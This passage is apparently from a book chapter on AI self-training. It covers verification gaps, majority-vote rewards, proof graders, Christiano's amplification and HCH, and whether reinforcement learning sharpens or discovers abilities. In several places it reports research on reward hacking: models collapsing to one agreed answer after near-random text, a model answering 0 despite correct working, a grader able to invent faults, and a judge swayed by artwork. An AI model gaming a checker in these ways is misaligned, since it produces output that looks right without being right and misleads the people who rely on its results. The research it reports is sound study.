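One possible checker is the model itself. It may recognise a good answer more reliably than it produces one, just as most people can check a finished sudoku faster than they can solve it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this margin the *generation–verification gap*. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers. A verifier g rates the answers, and f[g] stands for the answers that remain after dropping those with poor ratings. The gap is

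gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

If 40% of a model's answers are right, but 50% of the ones it rates highly are, a successor trained only on the highly rated answers gains about ten percentage points, minus whatever is lost in distillation. If the highly rated answers are right no more often than the model's answers overall, filtering gives the successor nothing extra to learn.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from 2023 and 2024 by having each model write 128 answers to each question and rate them. In school mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap, while the smallest had almost none. In 4×4 sudoku, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Smaller versions gained almost nothing, even though checking a sudoku looks easy. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size, probably because a model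 that never learnt a fact can't check an answer that depends on it.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in small and large models. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts also fell, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so stopped producing them. Each answer received only one rating, so better checking might have made the gap last longer.

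### Recognising facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between producing an answer and judging one. A *computational* gap exists where solving a problem is harder than checking the solution, as in sudoku. A *factual* gap exists where recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. An *aesthetic* gap exists where admiring writing like Shakespeare's is easier than producing it, and nobody can measure this gap objectively.

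To study the factual gap, the researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learnt to recognise the right answers before they could produce them, and they retained recognition better when later trained on other material. When the researchers replaced an answer with a new one, the models produced only the new answer but often accepted both.

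Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in newer commercial models. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

The gap may be larger for basketball scores than for trivia because the two studies used different wrong answers. The basketball test used scores that the researchers had altered, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes, which a model already finds plausible. If GPT 5.4 could reject its own wrong scores as easily as the altered ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. The trivia results suggest a much smaller gain, but Davidson and colleagues did not test this.

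### Why harder problems give worse training data

Suppose that a share p of attempts is right, and that a checker accepts a share t of the right answers and a share e of the wrong ones. Its *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)e).

For a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, 100,000 attempts give these results:

| Attempts that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
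|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 800 | 96% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 980 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |

The checker is equally good in every row. Precision falls because harder problems yield fewer right answers, while the number of wrong answers the checker accepts hardly changes. Making more attempts doesn't raise precision, since accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. To reach 90% precision on the hardest problems in the table, the checker could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers.

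This is awkward for the training route, which has the most to gain from problems that a system rarely solves. As the system improves, p rises, which helps, but e may rise too. When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used stronger models to write the answers, the gap shrank. They attribute this to the stronger models making mistakes that are harder to detect.

### Strict and loose tests of code

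Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much harm checker errors do. They trained Qwen3-14B to write complete video games for the Godot game engine from one-paragraph descriptions. Their strict check started each game and accepted it only if the engine reported no errors. In each round, the model wrote eight versions of every training game. The researchers then retrained the original model on 111 reference games and the new games that passed.

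The test used 25 descriptions of kinds of game absent from training. Over three rounds, the share of games that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. Coverage with 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%.

A looser check tested only whether the engine could open the project and quit. It accepted 887 of 888 games, of which just 73 passed the strict check. Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with the same number of new games, 67, but used the looser check to choose them. Of these, 54 were broken, and the trained model's launch rate was 8.6%, no better than before training.

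Even the strict check tests only whether a game starts. A judge that had no role in training counted the games that both launched and matched their descriptions. Their number rose about threefold, from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts, while clean launches rose almost fivefold. Training therefore improved performance on the check more than it increased the number of games users would want.

In a second experiment, on programming problems with hidden tests, the researchers controlled precision directly. They trained a smaller model on sets of 1,300 programs, of which a chosen share was correct:

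| Correct programs in the training set | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in new problems solved (percentage points) | 7.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The gain was almost proportional to precision. If this held at 9% precision, the level in the last row of the earlier table, the gain would be about 0.7 points, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the relationship below 25%. Wrong programs were sometimes useful too. In a related comparison, training only on programs that passed at least half, but not all, of their tests added two points.

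Wrongly rejecting correct programs did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Discarding three-quarters of the correct programs made no measurable difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Replacing a quarter of them with wrong programs lowered the score by 1.6 points. This result depends on training only on accepted answers. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely, so wrongly rejecting a correct program trains the model to avoid it.

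Zhou and colleagues also made four times as many attempts at each training problem. The extra attempts added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but brought no clear gain when the training set came from programs that had passed only some of the tests.

### Training on majority votes

Many questions have a definite answer that the developers don't know. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's own votes in place of known answers. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the most common one served as the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that matched it. The votes changed as the model trained.

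The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest without showing it the answers. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On another contest, a smaller model's single-attempt accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Training therefore did more than distil the original votes, probably because the votes improved during training.

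Some of the gain may have come from shorter answers. On the easiest problems in a separate test, average length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so some of the original model's answers may have been cut off. The method also helped less on harder problems. With the smaller model, accuracy rose by 45 points at the easiest of five levels and by 17 at the hardest.

Surprisingly, the method worked on AIME even though the vote was right on only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. For example, suppose that among ten answers the right one appears once, one wrong answer appears twice, and seven other wrong answers appear once each. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer, but training still correctly withholds the reward from the other seven wrong answers.

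This figure makes the training signal look better than it is, because both answers rewarded in the example are wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) also disputes the reassuring interpretation. Agreement among a model's answers rose much faster in its experiments when training used votes than when it used the true answers. As more answers agree on the same wrong one, fewer other wrong answers remain, so a larger share of the rewards is mistaken.

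*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same reward on much larger collections of problems. At first, training on votes improved the model about as fast as training on known answers. But when the model trained on votes over a difficult set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on known answers kept improving.

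The earlier two-move example shows why voting has this tendency. In that example, four rounds raised the better move's probability from 30% to 96%. If a vote decides which answer gets that boost, a wrong answer that starts at 30% also reaches 96%, while a right answer that starts at 20% falls to about 1%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a more general result, in which the most likely answer's probability approaches 1 whether or not it is right.

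Training on a small set of questions can hide this problem. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 AIME questions, its attempts at almost every question came to agree with each other. They then all earned the same reward, so learning stopped before accuracy collapsed. On a large collection, the model kept seeing new questions, and giving the same answer to all of them became an easier way to earn the reward than solving them.

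### Reward hacking

The collapse is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to give answers that satisfy the checker without being right. After the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model responded to nearly every question with almost random text followed by the same final answer. Because the answers agreed, the reward was close to its maximum.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that learnt to answer 0 to science questions when it was trained on votes among its own attempts. In one question about preparing a sugar solution, its working reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. It still earned full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

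A checker that does not use votes can have similar weaknesses. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the official judge for video games was a GPT-5.5 model that looked at the running game. Replacing plain coloured rectangles with randomly chosen artwork raised the art score to 1.8 times the original, without any change to the game's code. A model trained on this judge's scores could learn to decorate its games instead of making them work.

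Reward hacking can raise the false-positive rate during training. The 1% error rate in the table applies to a fixed mix of wrong answers. Training makes every accepted answer more likely, including wrong answers the checker accepted by mistake, so a growing share of the model's remaining wrong answers pass. A checker that looked accurate before training can therefore become unreliable during it.

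Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of the large collection was enough to find the peak.
- They took the votes from the original model and never updated them. Training became more stable and worked about as well, but this gives up the benefit of a teacher that improves along with its student.
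- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how strongly the votes agreed. The model kept improving through three passes and nearly matched training with known answers on the full set.

Later methods add outside evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, checks with external tools can overturn a popular wrong answer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), methods that only adjust the voting reduce the bias, but their reward still depends on the model's own answers.

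### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Voting is of little use for a mathematical proof, which has no short final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader had to list each proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score. If they gave s and the grader predicted s′, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

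The grader could hack this reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof and inventing the faults, which still earned it the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. After they included its judgement in the reward, the average quality of the first grader's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. These ratings are not independent evidence, because the meta-verifier also helped set the reward.

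The grader's scores then served as rewards for a model that wrote proofs. This model also had to assess its own proofs, and about a quarter of its reward depended on doing so honestly. Without such training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to rate it correct, even when the separate grader easily found faults.

### Using more compute to improve the checker

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find. If the grader had stayed the same, the generation–verification gap would probably have closed, as it did for Song and colleagues. Shao and colleagues propose keeping the gap open by giving the grader more compute too.

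For each new proof, the grader wrote many independent reports, and the meta-verifier checked every fault-finding report several times. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, it received full marks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to human experts. They trained the next grader on these labels. In effect, they ran expert iteration on the grader, using the results of many slow checks to train a single quick one. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

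Suppose one report has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. If reports were independent, the chance that 64 of them all missed it would be less than one in a million. But if each report also had a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, only about 4% of sound proofs would pass all 64. The meta-verifier makes repeated checking practical by removing invented flaws. Repetition still cannot reveal a flaw that the grader cannot recognise.

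For the hardest contest problems, the final system started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 reports checking each one, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts, not the system, graded these proofs. For the problems it fully solved, its proofs passed all 64 checks. When it failed, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

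This is the strongest reply to the worry about inexact checkers, and the earlier results do not rule it out. Song and colleagues rated each answer only once and did not train their verifiers on newly labelled mistakes. Even so, the largest Qwen-2 model's gap was 3.7 points when answers had to pass three kinds of check, compared with at most 2.5 points when they had to pass only one.

There is weaker evidence that the gap can be kept open over many rounds. Only two rounds ran without human grading, and the grader had first been trained on experts' scores. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no error rate. That rate would probably matter most on problems where correct proofs are rare, because false positives would make up a larger share of the proofs the grader accepts.

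Proofs may also suit this method unusually well. A grader can point to a faulty step, and another model can then examine that step without judging the whole proof again. By contrast, a model may have no way to work out a basketball score it never learnt. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not meaningfully improve GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 at judging facts overall. A better fact checker probably needs outside information, such as a database, more than extra compute.

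Aesthetic judgements are even harder to check. Two critics can agree on every detail of a novel and still disagree about whether it is good, and there may be no smaller question that would settle their disagreement. Asking a grader for 64 opinions would measure its taste more precisely, but wouldn't show whether that taste is good.

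## Amplification by dividing questions among copies

When nobody can reliably judge a whole answer, people may still be able to judge its parts. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used this idea to build a training method usually called *iterated distillation and amplification*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines their answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can handle harder questions in the next round.

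Christiano's aim was safety. He wanted very capable systems that would still try to help their users, without anyone having to write down a score for the systems to maximize. The method also matters for premise 4, because it might let the cycle run on questions that have no outside checker.

### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano matched his scheme to DeepMind's program part by part:

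| Part of the cycle | AlphaGo Zero | Christiano's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Quick system | A network with a policy p and a value estimate v | A question-answering system A |
| Amplification | A tree search of 1,600 steps, guided by the network | A procedure that calls A many times, for example to answer the parts of a question |
| Distillation | The policy learns to predict the search's choice of move | A learns to predict the procedure's answer |
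| Next round | A better policy makes the search stronger | A better A makes the procedure stronger |
| Fixed point | A policy that search no longer changes | A system that gains nothing by consulting its copies |
| Outside standard | The winner under the rules of Go | None |

Splitting questions is one possible way to amplify a system. Christiano also suggested having the system repeatedly update its working notes, which would let it think for longer.

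According to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the last row is the main difference from expert iteration. The rules of Go define winning, whereas in the paper's method the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits the question and weighs the parts.

### HCH, a tree of people consulting people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Each round of the cycle trains M to imitate Amp(M), so at a fixed point M = Amp(M).

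Christiano calls this limit *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, explains it by imagining a person called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

Suppose a city asks Hugh to choose between a tram line and a bus network. Christiano and colleagues outline how to split a question like this one, and the figures here are invented. Hugh asks three copies of himself to compare the designs' costs, usefulness and risks. Each copy asks three more:

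- *Cost.* One copy estimates construction at $900 million for trams and $300 million for buses. Another puts 30 years of maintenance at $300 million and $600 million. A third finds that disruption to the city would be about equal. The copy in charge of cost adds these up and reports that trams cost $300 million more.
- *Usefulness.* One copy forecasts 60,000 trips a day by tram and 40,000 by bus. The others find that delays would be similar and that both designs serve the main districts. The copy in charge reports 20,000 more trips a day by tram.
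- *Risks.* Three copies look for engineering, legal and financial problems, and find none that would affect the choice.

Over 30 years, the extra $300 million would pay for about 219 million extra trips, or $1.37 each. Hugh decides that the trips are worth the money and chooses trams. He never sees the construction estimates, and no copy below him sees the whole question. Deciding what the trips are worth is a value judgement, which Christiano and colleagues hope the system will learn along with the facts.

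This tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 people, but they never have to be brought together for training. In the first round, the system learns to imitate Hugh alone. In the second, it learns to imitate Hugh working with three copies of the first system, who together represent four people. The third round brings the total to 13. If every imitation were perfect, the system after n rounds would represent (3ⁿ − 1)/2 people, or 29,524 after ten rounds. Each training answer would still need only one person and three calls to the current system, and the finished system would answer in one call.

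Zhu distinguishes two versions of the limit. In *weak HCH*, the copies can only ask and answer questions. In *strong HCH*, they can also talk to one another directly and share a memory. He adds that no system produced in training would think like a tree of people.

### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with known answers so they could measure how well it worked. In one task, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the system has to say where an item ends up after the rule is applied a given number of times, fewer than 64.

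To find the position after 40 applications, one can ask where 20 applications take the item, then where another 20 take it from there. A system that can answer for 20 can therefore answer for 40 with two calls. Where a single application takes the item is a *primitive question*, which the procedure answers correctly from the data without consulting the system. Starting from primitive questions, the system can roughly double the number of applications it can handle at each level. The other tasks included finding the distance between two points in a network and working out a variable from a list of definitions.

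A hand-written program replaced the person. The researchers trained a second network to imitate how this program split questions and combined answers. This took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The main system learnt all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a system trained on correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question.

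The system was always less accurate than the procedure it imitated, at least in the one task where the researchers plotted the two separately. The procedure also lost accuracy at each deeper level, because it needed several correct subanswers. If a system is right 95% of the time and the next level needs two of its answers, the combined result is right only about 90% of the time. These losses stayed manageable because accuracy on the shallow questions kept rising, which let accuracy on the deeper ones rise too.

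The trained system also didn't have to follow the tree of subquestions. Running the same decompositions directly as a recursive program would have been inefficient for every task, and Christiano and colleagues note that the network might have found a quite different method. This supports premise 2, since a single network learned the results of many smaller calculations. It is little evidence about premise 4, because the splitting rule was known to be right, the primitive answers were always correct, and no person had to divide a messy question.

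### Trials with people and with books

Ought, a research non-profit, set out to study how people divide real tasks. The hope was that many people each thinking briefly could together do as well as one person thinking for a long time. In 2018, Zhu wrote that Ought was gathering data and might later publish many examples of people breaking tasks down. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) cited Ought's work and said that how far natural tasks can be divided was still an open question.

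In their own experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3 to summarize books averaging over 100,000 words, though it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage in about a fifth to a tenth of its length. The program then joined these summaries and had the model summarize them again, until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two, and the researchers trained the model on this data. These people didn't have to read whole books, which would have made each example over 50 times as expensive to collect.

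For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they were much better. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

Summaries of whole books were rated lower than any of the separate steps, because mistakes at every level ended up in the final summary. Extra training at the higher levels brought no measurable gain. A model trained only on the opening part of each book, up to the first summary of summaries, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, so the skill transferred to later passages and higher levels. Wu and colleagues suspect several causes for the lack of gain, including that each retrained model produced summaries unlike those it had trained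 on.

Some errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A love story that builds through many small details can also disappear, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary. The final summaries were less useful for answering questions about the stories than the longer set of summaries one level down.

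The experiment tested division more than distillation. Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarize a whole book directly, which would have required a model that could read far more text at once. It would also have saved little computation, since most of the computation went into reading the original passages. Many current models can read a whole novel, so length is largely no longer an obstacle for *Pride and Prejudice*, but it could still be one for any task too large for one copy to see in full.

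More recent systems train some of the skills the scheme needs. For example, PaCoRe trains a model to combine the findings of copies, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 trains one to divide theorems into parts. Neither is a test of whether the method works on questions of judgement.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

A tree of brief conversations might never produce the kind of insight that comes to one person after years of immersion, even if ordinary questions split well. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu raised this doubt using the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight he could not explain. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them.

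A friend once asked Ramanujan about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, which means x² = n(n + 1)/2. A tree of people who know only arithmetic could solve this by assigning each of the 451 possible values of n to a different copy. Only n = 288 works, with x = 204.

Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the problem for streets of every length. One that does so is

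√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)).

Stopping the continued fraction at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and so on. Every second value, beginning with 3/2, equals (2n + 1)/(2x) for some solution. For example, 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. When his friend asked how he had solved the problem, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it came to him.

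Zhu accepts that people can verify such results by reasoning in explicit steps. He doubts that explicit steps could reproduce the intuition that generated them, because he knows of no mathematician since Ramanujan who has reasoned in the same style. He asks about an AI theorem-prover that thinks like Ramanujan, because HCH is supposed to know whatever such a system knows. One commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how the prover functioned and then copy its reasoning. The computation this requires could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the prover, whereas Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a modest multiple of the prover's computation.

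If people can check a result, a tree could in principle find it by listing every possibility, but the list can be far too long. There are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, strings of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 30, and checking a billion a second would take 11 trillion years. If intuition narrowed each choice to three plausible symbols, checking the remaining 3.5 billion strings would take less than four seconds. A policy network narrows a search in the same way, and a training cycle might learn to do so in mathematics. But the cycle would have to start with results it could already find, and the most original results might be too far from those for the early rounds to reach.

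### Many short lives or one long one

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable statement of his views, gives a more optimistic answer. It holds that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. A person stuck on a mathematical problem can list possible approaches, try each one, and treat whatever remains as a new problem. Even listing approaches breaks down into noticing features of the problem and recalling where they have come up before.

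Zhu uses Fermat's last theorem to illustrate how long this might take. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. The factor of 100 is a guess, and a factor of 1,000 would give two trillion years. A more basic assumption is that the factor is finite at every step. Christiano thinks that chimpanzees fall below the threshold at which more time is enough, and that most people past some level of intelligence are above it. If a further threshold separated most people from Ramanujan, the calculation would fail because no amount of extra time would be enough.

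In 2018, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about a harder case, in which each copy lives for only a day. Each starts out knowing arithmetic and is bright enough to learn algebra by evening. Yudkowsky could not see how the copies would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method of training neural networks that has no simple everyday analogy. They could do it by carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program, but then none of them would understand the result. He was not even sure that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for a day would discover fire or invent the wheel.

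Yudkowsky saw blind execution mainly as a safety problem, because well-meaning copies could not steer a calculation they did not understand. It matters less if the question is only about ability. A tree that ran a brilliant program would give brilliant answers, as Bostrom's patient person could with pencil and paper, though someone would still have to find the program.

Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He thought that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. In his view, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far mental work can be divided, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed and running the experiment. Yudkowsky's example was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

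Christiano and colleagues also argue that ten copies need not do ten times as well as one, because even a 10% improvement in each round gives the system something to learn. The copies can work one after another when a task cannot run in parallel, and they have no careers or office politics to get in the way. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite having all these handicaps.

Accumulated knowledge is harder to handle. Someone who knows no calculus cannot design a rocket just by asking copies who don't know it either. Zhu thinks strong HCH might manage this by building up notes in its shared memory, with each person contributing like an ant in a colony, but he is unsure of the details. Some skills, such as translation, may rest on patterns that people cannot put into words. Zhu recalls Christiano saying that at some point the system would probably have to rely on these patterns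 without breaking them down further.

Unlike a person with only one day, a one-day copy can begin with something like long experience, because distillation carries over what the network learnt in every earlier round through its weights. Christiano and colleagues expected that a trained system might come to treat problems as a whole instead of in pieces. Its training answers would still come from the tree, so it could develop Ramanujan's sort of intuition only if the tree was already producing enough good mathematics to learn from.

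### Game results and opinions

A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so a beginner's games still contain information about which positions are good. A badly answered question provides no comparable outcome to learn from. In the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded than his method and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the experiments on algorithmic tasks.

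A machine can satisfy the equation M = Amp(M) and still give wrong answers. Suppose Hugh asks the machine whether a claim is true and simply repeats what it tells him. "Yes" and "no" then both satisfy the equation, and training would preserve whichever answer came first. Avoiding this requires either that the questions get easier until someone can answer them unaided, or that something else corrects the answers.

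One of the algorithmic tasks contained a loop of this kind. To find the first step on a route between two points, the procedure queried the system with that same question, sometimes drew a random neighbouring point as an alternative, and kept whichever seemed to lead to a shorter route. The system still learnt the task because the procedure could test for certain whether two points were connected. Lean provides a similar check for lemmas. In the tram line example, the lowest-level answers would be forecasts that nobody could check for years.

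A vote among several copies would remove some mistakes, but not the ones that most of the copies share. The person at the top can also correct a subanswer if the mistake is visible from there. In the book experiment, people judged each summary only against the text directly below it, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could earn a high rating. If such a mistake reaches the combined answer, the next system learns it as correct and passes it on to its own copies. Errors can therefore build up over the rounds as well as up the tree.

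Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a Go network that chooses slightly better moves when it runs longer, but only up to a point. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, then run it further from there. Without the results of games, they could not tell when the extra steps had stopped improving its play.

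## Sharpening or discovery: what language models gain from training on their own successes

AlphaGo Zero began with random play and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo, so its training led it to moves its first network would almost never have chosen. Language models, by contrast, have already learnt from a vast amount of human writing, so training on their own successful answers may only help them use that knowledge more reliably.

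Most of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks a model's final answers and rewards the correct ones. This is close to expert iteration, with repeated sampling as the search and a small training step after each batch of answers. The model before this training is called the *base model*.

### Two hypotheses

Let p be the base model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, q the trained model's chance, and K the largest feasible number of attempts.

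- *Sharpening:* q rises only on problems where p is at least about 1/K, which the base model would probably have solved within K attempts.
- *Discovery:* q also reaches a useful level on problems where p is far below 1/K.

The definitions need K because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. If K is 10,000, raising the chance of success per attempt from one in a thousand to one in two is sharpening. Raising it from one in a billion to one in two is discovery, because the base model would have had only about one chance in 100,000 of finding a solution within 10,000 attempts. A user who asks once would see nearly the same gain in both cases.

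The usual test compares the coverage, or pass@k, of the base and trained models as the number of attempts k grows. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving another 20. After training, it has an 80% chance of solving each of 60 of these problems and no chance of solving the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
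| Base model's coverage | 8% | 52% | 62% | 80% |
| Trained model's coverage | 48% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model's curve starts high and soon flattens. The base model's curve starts low, climbs steeply, crosses the trained model's at 14 attempts and levels off 20 points above it. If training only sharpened the model, the base model would catch up but not overtake it. The crossing means that training also made some problems harder for the model. A lead that the trained model kept even at a very large number of attempts would be evidence of discovery.

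### Hidden knowledge

Training a model on its own output cannot create information from nothing. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it can still make knowledge easier to use. A model can quickly calculate the probability it gives to a complete answer, but finding its most probable answer can take an impractical amount of computation. They define sharpening more narrowly, as shifting a model towards answers that score well on a measure of its own confidence, r_self. If β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best policy is

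π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r_self(y | x) / β).

When r_self is the logarithm of the answer's probability, this equals π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β, rescaled to sum to one. With β = 1/3, the power is 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model considered most probable. This often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely token at every step. Training the model on the selected answers also improved its performance, giving it some of the same benefit. Their theory shows that this kind of training depends on the base model giving enough probability to good answers, although deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement.

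In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) skipped the training and sampled from the base model's probabilities raised to a power α. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in an answer, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities.

This differs from sharpening each token choice separately. Suppose one answer has probability 0.40, and two others, which both begin with a different word, have 0.30 each. With α = 4, sharpening whole answers raises the first answer's probability to 0.61, but sharpening one word at a time lowers it to 0.16, because the other two answers give their shared first word a combined probability of 0.60.

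Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two other small models. They report that the sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems in MATH500 and beat it on the programming tasks in HumanEval. The sampler used no checker, and its repeated answers varied more. The original sampler was slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version 7 to 40 times faster that did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

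These results support the sharpening hypothesis, since the unchanged model reached similar scores with extra computation. But the two methods could have similar average scores and still solve different problems.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the pass@k test central to the debate. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. They found similar patterns in programming and in problems that involve images.

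In one of their own training runs, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while coverage with 256 attempts fell. They also compared six training algorithms. On new problems of the same kind, every trained model's accuracy with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's coverage with 256 attempts. Even if training only sharpens, these methods did not achieve much of the possible gain.

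By contrast, when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, its coverage rose at every number of attempts tested. So training can expand the set of problems a model solves, but in this case the new solutions came from DeepSeek-R1.

Mathematics and code are common in the text that base models learn from, so they might be unusually favourable to sharpening. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, therefore tested tasks that require a series of actions with software tools. They ran the base and released versions of Gemma-4-31B 128 times on each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop:

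| Version | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Released | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |

The released model was much more consistent, but its coverage was 56%, compared with 88% for the base model. Across 14 pairs of models and three benchmarks, the base model gained more from extra attempts in 36 of 42 comparisons. These comparisons are limited because the released models had undergone several kinds of training and the researchers turned off their extended reasoning. The base models also had a more forgiving interface for calling tools, though the released models performed worse with that interface.

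### How much the trained models lose

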